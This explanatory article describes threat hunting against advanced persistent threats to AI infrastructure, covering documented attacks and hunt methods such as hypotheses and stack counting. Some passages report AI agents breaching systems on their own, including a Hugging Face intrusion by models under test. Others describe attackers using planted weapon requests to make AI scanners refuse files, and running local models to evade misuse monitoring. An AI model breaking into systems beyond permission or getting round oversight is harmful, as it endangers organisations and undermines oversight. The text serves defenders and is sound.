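# Threat hunting against advanced persistent threats to AI infrastructure

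## What do threat hunting, advanced persistent threat and AI infrastructure mean?

Threat hunting is the search for attackers who are already inside a computer network and have not set off an alarm. Analysts search telemetry, the logs and measurements that systems record about their own activity, such as logins, running programs and network connections. They most want to find advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are skilled, well-resourced groups, usually backed by a state, that seek long and hidden access to a chosen target. AI infrastructure is the computers, networks, storage, software and accounts that organisations use to train, store and serve AI models. Its most obvious target for theft is a model's weights, the learned numbers that encode its abilities. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it.

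### How hunting differs from other security work

Most security monitoring relies on detection rules, which are stored queries that automatically raise an alert when they match. An analyst then decides whether each alert reflects a real attack. This process catches only behaviour that a rule's writer foresaw, and careful intruders try to avoid such behaviour. A threat hunter starts with a question, such as whether anyone has used an administrator's account while the administrator was on holiday, and searches the records for an answer.

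Vulnerability scanning and penetration testing look for weaknesses. A scanner checks machines for known flaws, such as a missing update, and produces the same report whether or not anyone has exploited them. In a penetration test, specialists attack a network with its owner's permission to learn how far a real attacker could get. Incident response deals with real intruders, but it begins after someone has found one. Responders work out how far the intrusion reached, then evict the intruder by removing all its access so that it cannot return by the same routes.

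NIST, the US standards institute, includes threat hunting among its security controls. *RA-10 Threat Hunting*, a page from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre at the US non-profit MITRE, contrasts hunting with firewalls, intrusion detection and similar tools. It describes the aim of hunting as tracking and disrupting attackers as early as possible in the attack.

Threat hunters search without waiting for an alarm because they assume a breach may already have happened. A lack of alarms is weak evidence that no intruder is present if the intruder would be good at avoiding them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company puts the chance of a hidden intruder at 10 percent, and its alarms catch one such intruder in five and never go off falsely. A month without alarms then lowers the chance only to about 8 percent (0.08 divided by 0.98). If the alarms caught 95 percent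 of such intruders, the same month would lower it to about half a percent.

Some people put the assumption more strongly, saying that every company either has been hacked or does not yet know that it has. Richard Bejtlich, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, looked into the origin of this well-known slogan on his blog, TaoSecurity (2018). Taken literally, the slogan is useless to a hunter because no search could produce evidence against it. In *OT Threat Hunting*, a guide to hunting in industrial systems, Lesley Carhart says hunters should shape each hypothesis so that they can either rule it out with confidence or show that the attack is happening and call in the responders.

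### What practitioners dispute

Carhart also observes that practitioners agree hunting is essential but rarely agree on what it is. Bejtlich and Robert M. Lee, a specialist in industrial security, had the best-documented argument about this in November 2018. Bejtlich held that hunting is simply a form of detection. He said incident responders find intruders either by matching activity against known signs, which junior staff mostly do, or by hunting, which takes up more of the senior staff's time. He saw no need for a separate hunting team.

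Lee did not want a permanent team either, but he thought the purpose of a hunt was to learn where an organisation would fail to detect or respond to an attack. Hunters pick a method that some group has used, work out how it would look in their own network, and check whether they have the people, records and tools to catch it at each step. Bejtlich replied that hunting exists to detect adversaries and that finding such gaps is a bonus. Lee answered that his own team had always hunted to find gaps.

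The disagreement affects how teams judge a hunt that finds no intruder. Such a hunt achieves little as detection, but as a test it can succeed by revealing that an important server keeps no record of logins. Lee warned that teams that measure hunting by the number of threats found will probably struggle to justify it.

Practitioners disagree about whether searching for a known attack method counts as hunting or matching. They also disagree about unplanned searches. Lee would not call them hunting, whereas Carhart accepts both scheduled and ad hoc hunts if they follow a structured, repeatable method. Both agree that responding to alerts is not hunting.

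### Where the practice came from

The word "hunting" came from the military. According to Bejtlich's *The Origin of Threat Hunting* (TaoSecurity, 2017), the US Air Force popularised "hunter-killer" missions in the mid-2000s, in which security teams searched data from their own side's systems, and sometimes took over the systems themselves, to find advanced intruders. Tony Sager, who led a vulnerability analysis group at the National Security Agency (NSA), commented that "Hunt" emerged there in the mid-to-late 2000s as a planned and sustained search. The agency could not search everywhere all the time, so it used intelligence about attackers to decide where to look.

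Bejtlich introduced the idea to civilian readers in a 2011 article called "Become a Hunter", which he wrote while directing incident response at General Electric. Senior investigators there took junior colleagues on "hunting trips" through the company's data to test new ways of finding intruders. When a method worked, the team was supposed to turn it into a routine that the alert analysts could repeat.

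One of those General Electric investigators, David Bianco, created the field's most familiar diagram, the Pyramid of Pain. He published it on March 1, 2013, eleven days after the security company Mandiant released a long report on a Chinese group it called APT1. Defenders focused on the report's list of internet domains and paid much less attention to its description of how the group's tools behaved. Bianco thought the description deserved more attention than the list.

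His pyramid ranks indicators of compromise, the traces of an attack, by how much trouble an attacker has when defenders detect and block them. File hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file's contents, are at the bottom. A hash almost never misidentifies a file, but changing a single bit of the file produces a different hash. Internet addresses come next, and an attacker can replace them easily. Domain names take slightly longer to replace because someone has to register and host them. Artifacts, the distinctive marks that a tool leaves on a network or a machine, rank above domain names. An oddly punctuated browser name is one example. Blocking artifacts forces the attacker to reconfigure the tool. If defenders block the tool itself, the attacker has to spend time finding or building another and learning to use it.

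Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) are at the top. They are an attacker's goals at each stage, the methods used to reach them, and the exact way the attacker carries out those methods. One of Bianco's examples is pass-the-hash, in which an intruder logs in with a stolen scrambled form of a password. Many tools can do this, but a defender who recognises the login pattern in Windows logs doesn't need to know which one the intruder used. Bianco adds in a companion post, detect-respond's *What Do You Get When You Cross a Pyramid With A Chain?* (2013), that defenders need a lot of resources to begin working at this level and modest resources after that, while the attacker must spend more resources every time a method stops working.

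Bianco bases this argument on experience and offers no measurements of what attackers actually spend. Hunting for behaviour also produces findings that stay useful longer but take more work to confirm. A known malicious hash is nearly conclusive evidence, but a suspicious login pattern may come from an employee working late.

### What the words in "advanced persistent threat" mean

The US Air Force coined the term "advanced persistent threat" around 2006. In PortSwigger's interview *Former military intelligence officer introduces idea of ‘network resident threats’*, Bejtlich credits Colonel Greg Rattray, who needed a name for Chinese intruders that people could use outside classified discussions. Bejtlich explained the term word by word in TaoSecurity's *What Is APT and What Does It Want?* (2010).

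"Advanced" means that the group can use a range of techniques, from public exploits for old flaws the target hasn't fixed to exploits it develops itself for unknown flaws. "Persistent" means that someone has given the group a mission and expects results. The group keeps up as much contact with the victim's machines as the mission needs, which may be very little. "Threat" refers to organised, funded and motivated people, not the malicious software they may use. Bejtlich listed political, economic, technical and military aims, and left out groups that steal money. A commenter from Mandiant defended the exclusion because thieves tend to leave once they have the cash. That part of the definition is now out of date, since security companies count North Korean groups that steal money among the APTs.

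Other commenters doubted that the term was needed. Marcus Ranum of the security company Tenable asked how an APT differed from a competently run intelligence operation and called the label marketing. The objection has some force, because knowing that a threat is "advanced" is little help in predicting which attacks to expect. NIST's official definition of an *advanced persistent threat* is an adversary with expertise and significant resources that pursues its objectives repeatedly over an extended period and adapts to the defender's resistance. The definition does not mention states. Adaptation matters most to a hunter, because the group may have learned to avoid a rule that caught it last year.

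### One intrusion, stage by stage

A hypothetical intrusion at a company that trains AI models shows where the records come from. The attacker gains entry by signing in with a password that an engineer typed into a fake login page. The company's identity system records a login from an unfamiliar device. The attacker then gains a foothold by installing a small program on the engineer's laptop. The program starts whenever the laptop does and contacts an outside server for instructions. The laptop runs endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records activity on each machine, raises alerts and can isolate the machine from the network. EDR records the program's first start and its connections, but nobody looks at these records if no detection rule matches them.

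The next step is credential theft, in which the program reads access keys saved on the laptop. The attacker uses one of them to sign in to the training cluster as the engineer. Moving from one machine to others like this is called lateral movement. After that, the attacker does not need to run any malicious software, and every login is technically valid. To notice anything, the defender needs a baseline, a description of normal activity that makes unusual activity easier to spot. For instance, the baseline could show that this engineer has never listed the contents of the weight store before.

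During collection, the attacker gathers files in one place, which leaves records of large reads and perhaps of a new archive. Next comes exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of the network. It leaves traces in the egress, which is all traffic leaving the network or a protected part of it. An attacker may keep each transfer small, so exfiltration can be easier to detect in the total over several weeks than in any one day's traffic.

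Dwell time is the time between the attacker's entry and its discovery. A hunter who missed the entry can still shorten the dwell time by finding the intruder at a later stage, if the systems kept their records long enough.

### The two catalogues of attacker behaviour

Hunters who look for behaviour need a shared list of behaviours, and MITRE maintains two. ATT&CK covers computer networks in general. It calls the attacker's goals "tactics" and the ways of reaching them "techniques". MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 more specific sub-techniques and 178 groups of attackers in the part that covers company networks. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* matches the middle of the invented intrusion: attackers obtain the credentials of existing accounts and use them to enter, stay or gain further privileges. MITRE notes that they may use no malware at all, to make their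 presence harder to detect. A hunter may then find very little at the lower levels of Bianco's pyramid.

ATLAS does the same job for AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, explain that traditional security models remain essential but miss some routes of attack that AI introduces. Even so, 14 of the 16 tactics in the July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) refer back to a counterpart in ATT&CK; the exceptions are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it. One entry, MITRE's *AI Artifact Collection*, covers gathering models, datasets and related telemetry to steal them or use them in a later attack. ATLAS also grades its techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized, so hunters can distinguish emerging threats from mature ones.

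### A map of AI infrastructure

In outline, developers send code from their laptops to a training cluster, which reads training data from storage and writes model weights back. Inference servers then load the finished weights and answer users' requests. Administrators run all of this through the control plane, which is the set of accounts and interfaces for managing a cloud or cluster. Suppliers provide something at every step.

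| Part | What it does | What an attacker could want from it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer laptops and code | Engineers write and test training code | Research secrets, saved credentials, the power to alter code |
| Software dependencies | Outside packages that the code loads | The power to run altered code on many machines |
| Training cluster and scheduler | AI chips, and the program that assigns jobs to them | Computing power, unfinished weights, research secrets |
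| Data and weight storage | Holds training data and saved models | Weights, customer data, the power to tamper with either |
| Inference servers | Hold the weights and answer requests | Weights, customers' prompts, computing power |
| Control plane | Creates accounts, grants access, starts machines | Credentials that open the other parts, the power to switch off logging |
| Management hardware | Small controllers that let staff repair servers remotely | Control beneath the operating system, where EDR sees little |
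| Suppliers | Cloud, chip, software and data companies | A trusted way in, customer data, research secrets |

Weights appear in three rows, so a company that guards only its storage leaves two other places where an attacker could copy them. Real networks also contain many smaller systems between the rows. MITRE's description of lateral movement lists model registries, which keep track of finished models, along with experiment trackers, notebooks and training pipelines. It also includes AI agents, which commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

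The ATLAS version of MITRE's *Valid Accounts* explains that a stolen password or API key, the code a program uses to identify itself to a service, can give an attacker access to more models and data and may let the attacker change them. Tampering can then spread, because models or datasets with hidden malicious commands can affect many of the systems that fetch them from a shared registry, as MITRE's *AI Artifacts* describes. A hunter therefore has to find out who changed a model as well as who copied it.

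## Who has attacked AI infrastructure, and how?

Most known attackers of AI infrastructure wanted money and used ordinary techniques. They logged in with stolen keys, broke into servers exposed to the internet, or tampered with software packages that many companies install. Fewer known attacks are linked to states, and public accounts of those attacks usually give less detail. Nobody has publicly confirmed that an intruder copied the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). However, criminals have stolen proprietary models from other companies, and outsiders have used an unreleased frontier model without its developer's permission.

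### State espionage

The fullest account concerns UNC6508, Google's label for a group it links to China. The group broke into North American research institutions through REDCap, a web platform researchers use to build databases and surveys. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers breached North American research institutions via REDCap servers*, the activity ran from September 2023 to at least November 2025, and the intruders stayed hidden in victims' networks for more than a year. They stole credentials with custom malware and, according to the malware catalogue Malpedia, altered victims' email rules to forward sensitive messages to a Gmail account.

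Google attributes the campaign to UNC6508 with high confidence. According to Security Affairs' *China-linked actor spent two years inside medical research networks*, it based this on the intrusions' shared infrastructure, common backdoor and focus on medical and defence research. Those facts tie the intrusions to one another, but the link to the Chinese state rests more on the choice of targets, which resembles that of earlier Chinese espionage. Besides AI, the group sought medical research and US defence strategy, Google engineer Patrick Whitsell told Cybersecurity Dive.

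In September 2026 Google reported that it suspects UNC6508 of a new tactic, installing open-weight models, which anyone can download, inside cloud networks the group had already breached. The models ran on the victims' own computers, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*. This kept the group's prompts away from the companies that sell access to models and watch for misuse, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). Google only suspects this activity, and SiliconANGLE names neither the victims nor the models.

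Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes another suspected Chinese group that used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One tool, Hexstrike, mapped the targets' exposed systems and chose its own next steps. Another, Strix, looked for vulnerabilities and checked whether they were real. Google does not report that the group broke into either target.

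Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) reports that attackers used Cairn, an open-source framework for AI agents, to breach their targets autonomously. Unit 42 is the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. AI developers depend on the semiconductor industry for their chips. The choice of targets alone isn't enough to attribute the attacks to a government, although a spy service would want such targets.

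Earlier attempts on AI companies relied on email. *Artificial Sweetener* (2024), by the email security company Proofpoint, describes a May 2024 campaign against fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading US AI organisation. The emails carried an attachment that installed a remote-control program called SugarGh0st. Proofpoint did not attribute the campaign to a state with high confidence. In October 2024 OpenAI disclosed that a suspected China-based group using the same program had emailed its employees, posing as a ChatGPT user with a problem. After a tip from an outside source, OpenAI found that its filters had stopped the emails before they reached company inboxes.

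The security company CrowdStrike (2026) headed the press release for its report on the technology sector "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build". On its blog, it wrote more cautiously that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target" for Chinese groups. Both documents attribute to China-linked groups more than 58 percent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions in the sector in the year to March 2026. Neither names a stolen model or an AI laboratory that lost research. The figure supports the view that Chinese groups often break into technology companies, but it doesn't show what they took.

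Competitors can also copy a model's abilities without breaking in, through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the existing model's answers. Google considers unauthorised distillation of its Gemini models a form of intellectual property theft. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that some campaigns against Google's models have used more than 100 million prompts. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of distilling US frontier systems on an industrial scale (eWeek, *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP*). Distillers send prompts as customers do and never access the weights, so searching the network for intruders will not find them.

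### Crime

The most far-reaching criminal case began with LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that connects a company's applications to several model providers and often holds the API keys for all of them. On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two tampered versions to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. GitLab's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) traces the attack to a compromised copy of Trivy, a vulnerability scanner, which exposed an access token before the tampered versions were published.

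The malware stole credentials and spread to clusters run with Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many machines. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, described both behaviours in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). The attackers accidentally revealed the malware when their code started copies of itself at an exponential rate until it crashed FutureSearch's system, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. They then used bots to flood the public discussion of the problem and closed the discussion from a maintainer's account.

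Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's founders Dholakia and Jaff, gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. Integrity360 puts the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload. A company that installed LiteLLM at noon would have been exposed only if Integrity360's timeline is correct.

A criminal group called TeamPCP, which Google tracks as UNC6780, claimed responsibility, and Google treats the claim as true. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that TeamPCP took cloud keys and code-repository tokens from the machines victims use to build software, then made money from these credentials by partnering with ransomware and extortion gangs.

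One victim was Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Mercor said it was one of thousands of organisations affected (teiss, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*). Meta suspended its work with Mercor because the breach may have exposed how AI companies train their models (The Next Web, 2026, *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk*). It is unclear what information about training methods the thieves obtained.

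By September, TeamPCP had published tampered packages on three public repositories and was hiding files in the project folders of AI coding assistants, where they looked like ordinary clutter. It also put extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons into its code. According to SiliconANGLE, the likely purpose was to make AI security scanners refuse to read the file and so miss the malicious part. The group sells the AI credentials it collects to other criminals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*.

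Other criminals attack AI software directly. Microsoft (2026) investigated three such compromises and published the results in August without naming a group:

| Software | Likely route in | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM gateway | A flaw in a gateway exposed to the internet | Took providers' keys and database records, installed programs that mine cryptocurrency, added a login key for later use |
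| RAGFlow, which lets models search documents | An exposed application; the exact flaw is unknown | Altered the program so that it passed on every new provider key a customer entered |
| Kestra, which runs automated workflows | A flaw that let attackers skip the login | Read secrets belonging to neighbouring programs, mined cryptocurrency |

The RAGFlow attackers left the least noticeable traces, with no mining program and no interactive session. But they made the server contact an outside address several days before they ran any code on it, so monitoring its outgoing connections could have given an early warning. In the LiteLLM case, the attackers also removed rival miners, which suggests they expected other criminals to have found such machines first.

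Some criminals steal AI models for ransom. Google's incident response firm, Mandiant, investigated a case in which thieves took drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare company and threatened to publish both unless it paid. Mitchell reports that other thieves took source code, prompts and model scripts from a company that generates media with AI. Both thefts were from inside the victim's network, but nothing in the accounts suggests that the models were frontier models.

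More often, attackers want to use a model that someone else pays for. They take over an account or cloud service that provides access to a hosted model, then use or sell that access, which security researchers call LLMjacking. Victims have received cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars for fraudulent use, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). Mitchell reports that average underground prices for AI accounts more than doubled during 2026. In one intrusion, an attacker found an exposed GitHub token, used it to enter the victim's cloud, then switched on the AI services and requested a larger GPU quota through the control plane, as any customer would.

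Attackers have been stealing computing power through Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI work across many machines, since at least September 2023. Ray's developers designed it for use inside a trusted network, so its interface for submitting jobs did not require a password. This weakness was publicly known throughout the two campaigns that the security company Oligo described. *ShadowRay* (2024) covers the first, in which attackers submitted their own jobs to Ray clusters on the open internet, mostly to mine cryptocurrency. Some of those clusters also held passwords, datasets and models. *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025) covers a later campaign in which hijacked clusters attacked other clusters.

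In a 2026 ransom case, AI agents broke into the victim's systems. According to OODA Loop's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, the attacker told Unit 42 during negotiations that frontier models and specialised agent software had carried out the break-in. OffSeq's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* adds that the agents hijacked the victim's own cloud AI services once inside. Extortionists have reasons to exaggerate, so the claim about frontier models needs evidence beyond the attacker's word.

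### Insiders

The clearest case of AI trade-secret theft involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google who began copying confidential files in May 2022. The files described the chips and software of Google's AI supercomputers but did not include model weights. According to the US indictment, Ding pasted the material into a notes program on a company laptop, saved the notes as PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Google checked Ding's network history in late December 2023, after learning that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese AI company, and found uploads going back more than a year. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

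A second prosecution has not reached a verdict. On October 9, 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot, in *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026), reported that OpenAI saw no sign of access to model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

North Korea places its own people inside companies by having them get remote technology jobs under false identities. CrowdStrike tracks these workers as FAMOUS CHOLLIMA and considers their main motive to be raising money for the regime. Because they have real accounts and company laptops, an employer that looks only for break-ins won't find them.

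Contractors can cause similar trouble. In April 2026 a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. A contractor's employee appears to have been involved. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported the access, citing a source. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that the group had gone further, The Next Web reported.

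The group may have benefited from the LiteLLM attack. According to TechYes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, which retells Bloomberg's reporting, the members guessed the model's online address from details exposed in the Mercor breach. TechYes is a weak source for this. If the account is right, the compromise of a vulnerability scanner led, through the LiteLLM gateway and the data supplier Mercor, to unauthorised use of an unreleased frontier model within weeks. The group used the model but did not obtain its weights.

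### Tests of defences

In October 2026, researchers at the security startup Cathedral sent AI agents into Anthropic's business systems. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. Cathedral said its agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. It also said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. The accounts suggest that a company's business software can be easier to enter than the systems that hold its models.

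An intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for the public, was unusual because an AI agent carried it out. According to *Security incident disclosure* (2026), in July 2026 the agent uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's dataset-processing software. The agent ran code on one machine, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. It reached some internal datasets and service credentials, but the company found no tampering with public models. A monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security signals flagged the intrusion. TechCentral.ie (2026) reported that OpenAI later confirmed its own models had carried out the intrusion while being tested.

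Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it published its account of the attack. It described stolen credentials followed by lateral movement, which could equally have been the work of a criminal or a spy.

### How capable the attackers had to be

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research institute RAND, sets out a five-level scale of operational capacity that can be used to compare such cases. Each level is defined by the people, time and money behind an attack. The levels describe the operation, so a simple phishing email is a low-level operation even if a powerful state sends it. Public accounts rarely give an attacker's budget, so the placements below are rough judgements.

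| Level | Approximate resources | Cases that seem to fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 | The Mythos group's guess, apart from its inside help |
| 2. Opportunistic professional | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Hijacked Ray clusters, Microsoft's three cases, most LLMjacking |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | TeamPCP, the extortion gangs, Linwei Ding |
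| 4. Standard operation by a leading cyber power | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Possibly UNC6508 |
| 5. Top-priority operation by a leading cyber power | A thousand specialists, years, up to $1 billion, with methods ahead of public knowledge | None publicly known |

UNC6508 may belong lower. It stayed for years and wrote its own malware, but it entered through vulnerable web servers, which a smaller team could have done.

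The RAND study also sorts 38 attack vectors, or ways of reaching model weights, into nine groups. Public cases are plentiful in three of them: running unauthorised code, using existing credentials, and attacking the supply chain. The login flaw in Kestra is an example of a fourth, undermining the system that controls access. The open Ray clusters fall into a fifth, bypassing the main defences. Distillation belongs to a sixth, AI-specific vectors. North Korea's fake employees are an example of a seventh, human intelligence, which also includes bribery and extortion.

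The last two groups contain almost no cases. One is unauthorised physical access to the machines. The other is unusual ways of reaching data or networks, such as eavesdropping, crossing into a network with no outside connection, or reading secrets from a chip's electrical emissions. The closest to an example is the recording device allegedly hidden at OpenAI.

### Why successful espionage may be missing

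Those gaps in the record are hard to interpret, because the attackers most able to carry out the missing kinds of attack are also the best at avoiding detection. Spies benefit from going unnoticed, while criminals tend to reveal themselves. An extortionist has to contact the victim, a cryptocurrency-mining program slows the machine, and stolen model access appears on a bill.

Public reports can give a distorted picture of who attacks AI companies, because some kinds of intrusion become public more often than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals and spies each break into 40 AI companies, and that half of the criminal intrusions become public but only one in twenty of those by spies do. The public would know of 20 intrusions by criminals and two by spies.

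Victims also keep some attacks quiet. Someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details about the design of its technology. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but the public didn't learn of it until the press reported it in 2024, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). OpenAI has not publicly indicated that a government was responsible.

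CrowdStrike found that criminals carried out 65 percent of the hands-on operations it observed against technology companies, meaning those in which a person typed commands inside the victim's network. States therefore carried out at most 35 percent. FAMOUS CHOLLIMA accounted for 47 percent of the state-sponsored operations, so all other state groups together carried out at most about 19 percent of the total. These figures cover technology companies in general. They support preparing for criminals first, but they cannot show that spies are rare, because they include only the intrusions CrowdStrike observed.

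### Techniques seen so far

The table matches the cases to entries in ATT&CK and ATLAS. Microsoft and Google published some of these matches, and the others follow from MITRE's definitions. All but three entries come from ATT&CK, which is not specific to AI, so a security team that has never worked with AI would recognise most of what happened.

| Technique | Entry | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
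| Exploit Public-Facing Application | ATT&CK T1190 | LiteLLM gateway, Kestra, REDCap servers |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software | ATLAS AML.T0010.001 | TeamPCP's tampered LiteLLM packages |
| Phishing | ATT&CK T1566 | Emails to AI researchers and OpenAI staff |
| Valid Accounts | ATT&CK T1078 | UNC6508's stolen credentials, North Korean workers |
| Unsecured Credentials: Credentials in Files | ATT&CK T1552.001 | Provider keys taken from the LiteLLM gateway |
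| Command and Scripting Interpreter | ATT&CK T1059 | Commands launched by the LiteLLM gateway and Kestra |
| Masquerading | ATT&CK T1036.005 | Malware named after system services on the LiteLLM machine |
| Account Manipulation: SSH Authorized Keys | ATT&CK T1098.004 | Login keys added for later use at LiteLLM and RAGFlow |
| Email Forwarding Rule | ATT&CK T1114.003 | UNC6508's copies of victims' email |
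| Exfiltration to Cloud Storage | ATT&CK T1567.002 | Linwei Ding's uploads |
| AI Artifact Collection | ATLAS AML.T0035 | Models and prompts stolen for extortion |
| Extract AI Model | ATLAS AML.T0024.002 | Unauthorised distillation |
| Resource Hijacking | ATT&CK T1496 | Cryptocurrency mining on Ray and Kestra, LLMjacking |

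## How is a threat hunt carried out?

Threat hunters turn a worry about a possible intruder into a question they can answer from an organisation's records. For example, a hypothetical company trains AI models on 4,000 GPU machines, all started from the same template. Its hunters worry that an intruder who reached one of these machines would find a way to keep access after a restart. They have to decide what signs this would leave, check that the machines record them, search the records and explain what they find.

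### Choosing a question and stating a hypothesis

Practitioners disagree about which part of an attack to look for first. *Hunt Evil*, a guide from the hunting-software company Sqrrl, advises hunting most often for the last stages, such as exfiltration, because by then the attacker is about to succeed. Daszczyszak, Ellis and colleagues (2019), in *TTP-Based Hunting*, a MITRE report for US Cyber Command, mention starting with the early stages instead, because a late discovery may leave no time to respond. They list several other ways to set priorities and know of no research showing that one works better than another.

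The company's hunters choose persistence, ATT&CK's term for the methods an intruder uses to keep access. It suits a first hunt because a program that survives restarts has to stay on the machine, where hunters can still find it weeks later.

The hunters then write a hypothesis, a statement that a search could show to be wrong. The standard guidance is *Generating Hypotheses for Successful Threat Hunting* (Lee and Bianco, 2016), a paper from the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. A hypothesis starts from an observation, which may be as small as an event that looks wrong, and must be testable with data the hunters can get. Lee and Bianco name three sources of hypotheses: intelligence about attackers or one's own organisation, awareness of what is happening on the network, and the hunter's expertise.

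| Weak hypothesis | What is wrong with it | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker is somewhere in our network | No search could rule it out | An intruder has added a background service to a training machine in the past 30 days |
| Someone is stealing our data | It covers too many kinds of data and too many routes out | Someone is hiding financial data in DNS lookups to get it out |
| A file with this hash is on a server | A detection rule can check this, and the attacker can easily change the hash | Someone copied a program from another machine, and a scheduled task then ran it |
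| An intruder used a stolen password last winter | The login records go back only 90 days | In the past 90 days, an account logged in from a device its owner does not have |

The second improved version adapts an example from *The PEAK Threat Hunting Framework*, a guide from Splunk, which sells software for searching logs. The original example says an attacker "may be" sending data out through DNS lookups, the requests computers send to turn a website's name into an address. Most networks let these requests out. No search could refute the claim as worded, so hunters should drop the "may".

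Hypotheses can also be too narrow. *An Interview Study on Third-Party Cyber Threat Hunting Processes* (Maxam and Davis, 2024) gives the example of a particular group exploiting a particular flaw in a VPN server, then moving to the machine that manages the network's accounts. Hunters could refute this in an afternoon by showing that the server never had the flaw, but they would have learned nothing about a group that came in another way.

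Splunk recommends defining the scope of a hunt by writing down the actor, behaviour, location and evidence (ABLE). The hunters do not specify an actor, because many groups install services. The behaviour is adding a service that restarts with the machine, the location is the 4,000 training machines, and the evidence is each machine's daily list of services and its EDR records.

### Checking that the records exist

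Much of the evidence of an intrusion is short-lived, so a company that did not record it at the time usually cannot recover it later. If the company keeps records for only 30 days, it will have no record of somebody installing a service six weeks ago, although the service may still be running. Hunters therefore need both the current list of services and the history of changes to it.

Daszczyszak and colleagues suggest simple checks, such as counting records by day to find periods when collection stopped, and by machine to find machines that never reported. At the example company, 12 of the 4,000 machines have sent nothing for a week. The cause might be a crashed logging program or an intruder who switched it off, so the hunters investigate before going further. The hunters can also compare two sources. If one machine recorded a connection to a second machine that has no record of it, something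 on the second machine may be hiding activity.

Storage limits how much data a company can keep. Daszczyszak and colleagues cite an experiment in which 100 to 200 megabytes of audit data per Windows workstation per day were enough to detect 85 percent of the malware that ran. At that rate, 4,000 machines would produce 400 to 800 gigabytes a day, or 12 to 24 terabytes a month. That is a modest amount for a company with 4,000 GPU machines, though the estimate is only a rough guide because training machines usually run Linux.

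### Counting rare values

The hunters now run their query. They count the machines that run each service and sort the services from rarest to most common. This method is called stack counting, or stacking.

| Background service | Machines running it | What the hunters know |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar service | 3 | Nothing yet |
| Storage program, new version | 212 | An update is under way |
| Storage program, old version | 3,788 | Due for the update |
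| Job scheduler's helper | 4,000 | Part of the template |
| GPU monitor | 4,000 | Part of the template |

The unfamiliar service is worth investigating because the machines are supposed to be identical, so each service should be on all of them or none, unless someone is partway through a change. The same count would be almost useless on 4,000 engineers' laptops, because people install different programs and hundreds of them might appear on three laptops or fewer. *Hunt Evil* recommends stacking for machines with a similar function and warns that listing the temporary files on 100,000 varied machines would produce an enormous set of results.

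Stacking can miss malware in two ways here. If the hunters count services only by name, they will miss malware that uses the name of a real service, as the attackers' program did on the LiteLLM machine that Microsoft investigated. Counting the hash of each service's program file as well would distinguish the two. Stacking would also miss a malicious service that an intruder had added to the template, because it would be on all 4,000 machines, just like the job scheduler. To catch it, the hunters would have to compare the machines with a separately kept list of approved services.

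### Explaining what turned up

Most odd findings have innocent explanations. Daszczyszak and colleagues name system administrators as one of the most common sources of false leads, because they run scripts, change accounts and move between machines much as intruders do. Developers and badly configured software also cause false leads. Hunters can even mistake their own data-collection scripts for an attacker's tools.

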